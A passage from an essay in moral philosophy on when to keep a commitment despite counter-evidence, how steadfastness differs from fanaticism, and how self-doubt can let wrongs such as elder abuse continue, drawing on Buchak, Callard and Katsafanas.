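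Acting without looking for more evidence can be rational when looking would do harm. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, for someone who maximises expected value, evidence that can be gathered without any loss never makes a decision worse on average, and improves it if the evidence might change what they do. But gathering evidence often does involve a loss. In one of Buchak's examples, a driver can take ten badly injured people to hospital in his van, which probably works, or one of them in his car. Suppose saving ten is worth 10 units, saving one is worth 1, and he is 90% sure of the van. The van is then worth 9 and the car 1. If the ten would die while he checked the engine, checking would lose 8 units, so he should take the van without checking.

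Usually a delay does less harm than that. Buchak shows that in those cases committing is more likely to be rational when delay would do a lot of harm, when one is already confident, and when any evidence against the claim is likely to be inconclusive. She also thinks people may reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes, and that some who do could turn down even free evidence because it might mislead them. But she doesn't think faith can make up for a lack of evidence. In *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), a letter on the blog Why Evolution Is True, she says that people shouldn't make themselves highly confident when the evidence doesn't support it.

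*Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* (Buchak, 2017) argues that people who keep to a commitment despite evidence against it can complete long, risky projects that they would otherwise abandon. Its examples are mostly about facts, but the reasoning also applies to values. Suppose Marta has given up a promising career to foster a disabled boy, and is 90% confident that looking after him is worth more than the career. During a bad winter she often feels that it isn't. A bad winter is weak evidence, and if she reopened the question every time she was exhausted, the boy would never feel safe. Marta can keep her commitment through the winter even if her confidence drops to 75%, without pretending that it is still 90%.

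In *What Good Is Commitment?* (2009), the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun questions whether people need commitments to have lives that are meaningful and their own. Somebody might care about one thing after another and plan only provisionally. Calhoun treats commitment as one style of managing the future, which suits some people better than others. This seems right about someone who takes up painting for three years and then prefers sailing. It is less convincing about Marta, because the boy has come to rely on her, and her commitment is useful to him whether or not it suits her temperament.

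Some people commit themselves to a value before they have much sense of what is good about it. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Agnes Callard gives the example of a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't be acting on her love of the music, because she doesn't love it yet, and she isn't just after a good grade, because that wouldn't satisfy her. Callard says the student has a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value she hopes to understand better later. The student knows that her present appreciation is defective and wants to improve it.

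*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, criticizes her examples as strangely joyless because the people in them respect a pursuit intellectually but have no desire to engage in it. A real music student might like a few of the tunes and want to hear more. But in morality, people often respect a value without wanting to act on it. The man may come to suspect that he should take honesty more seriously long before he feels uneasy about lying for a friend. He could start by refusing to tell smaller lies and paying attention to what happens to the people he would have deceived.

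People can aspire to bad values in the same way. A recruit to a violent gang may be ashamed that he flinches, think that his present appreciation is defective, and work hard to become someone who doesn't flinch. If he succeeds, he will be glad he persisted, but that won't show that he was right to, any more than a brainwashed man's gratitude shows that his captors were right. People who are trying to acquire a value therefore need some evidence that doesn't depend on their having acquired it. The music student can ask people who love many kinds of music whether it was worth the trouble, and the recruit could talk to men who have left the gang.

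### What separates a steadfast person from a fanatic?

If Marta can keep going when the evidence turns against her, a fanatic might claim to be doing the same. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019), the philosopher Paul Katsafanas examines an account that he finds in Locke, Kant and others. On this account, fanatics never waver, refuse to expose their ideal to rational criticism, and claim some authority for it other than reason. Katsafanas objects that this could describe a peaceful and tolerant person. He proposes four features instead:

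1. The fanatic holds at least one sacred value, which they won't trade for ordinary goods or seriously question.
2. They need to treat the value as unconditional in order to hold their sense of self together.
3. They feel that the value is under threat if other people don't accept it.
4. They identify with a group that shares it.

Suppose Hannah, a Quaker, went to prison rather than fight in a war, and no argument would persuade her to kill anyone. She has a sacred value, but when her neighbours enlist, she is sorry and still has them to dinner. The organiser of Nora's group might hold that animals are sacred and be no more of a fanatic than Hannah. It is more worrying if he can't bear disagreement from anyone near him and tells new members to drop their old friends.

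Katsafanas explains well why fanatics are dangerous to others. His account is less useful for deciding whether a value is right, since Hannah could be wrong about war and a fanatic could be right about animals. The fourth feature may also be too narrow. A man who plans a bombing alone in his bedroom seems fanatical, though he might imagine a group that would approve.

A simpler way to tell steadfast people from fanatics might be to ask what would change their minds, because fanatics can't say. Marta can answer easily. She would stop fostering the boy if he were frightened of her husband, or if he would clearly do better with an aunt who wanted him. She can disregard a bad winter partly because she knows which problems would be reasons to stop.

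But Hannah fails the test, and so would almost anyone asked whether to torture a child for fun. It would be absurd to call them all fanatics. Some fanatics would also pass. A man who believes an action is right only if his leader commands it can say exactly what command would change his mind. The organiser might pass by saying he would reconsider if someone proved that animals feel nothing, knowing that nobody is likely to.

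The test works better if the person names something that could realistically happen, and then responds when it does. The organiser had predicted that most families give up meat within a year of losing a child to the cause, so he ought to care that a former member knows of no family that did. If he answers that those families haven't suffered for long enough, he was never willing to let the evidence count. Since people are poor at predicting their own behaviour, Marta might tell her sister now what would make her stop, and ask her sister to remind her of it.

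It also matters who is harmed if the person turns out to be wrong. Hannah went to prison for her own refusal to fight, whereas following the organiser's advice would mean that Nora's parents lose their daughter. A person who asks others to bear the consequences of a commitment should be readier to reconsider it than someone who bears them alone, and should listen to those others in particular.

### When doubt lets a wrong continue

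Doubting oneself can also harm other people. Suppose Ruth works in a care home and sees a colleague slap a resident who has dementia and can't complain. Ruth is horrified, but she has been reading about how upbringing shapes moral feelings. Nobody hit her as a child, while her colleague comes from a strict family where slaps were normal. She wonders whether her horror is only a habit and decides to think about it for a month, during which he slaps residents on most of his shifts.

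Suppose she is 95% confident that reporting him would be right, and that it would then be worth 100 units. If she is wrong, she will have put him through an inquiry he didn't deserve, a loss of 10 units. Reporting him now is worth 95 − 0.5 = 94.5 units. If she could learn the truth first without losing anything, she would avoid the small chance of a mistake and expect 95. Learning the truth is therefore worth only half a unit to her, and one more slap would surely do more harm than that. The man who was asked to lie about the ring was less confident, and a mistake would have been far more serious, so learning the truth was worth 8 units to him.

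Ruth's doubt may also be partly self-interested. She dreads the row a report would cause, and another week of reflection puts it off. Her colleague may encourage the doubt by telling her she is too sensitive. People who do wrong often benefit when those who notice it distrust their own judgement. Advice to doubt one's values probably affects conscientious people most, so it could leave more of the decisions to people who never doubt themselves.

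A fanatic could use similar arithmetic to justify almost anything. The organiser might claim that every week of factory farming means a loss of a million units, and that there is no time left to argue. Ruth's figures are more credible, because people who disagree about much else would accept that slapping a helpless man is seriously wrong. Her proposed action is also modest. If she reports her colleague and is mistaken, the manager can question the other staff and clear him. If the organiser set fire to a barn and killed the night watchman, nobody could undo the death.
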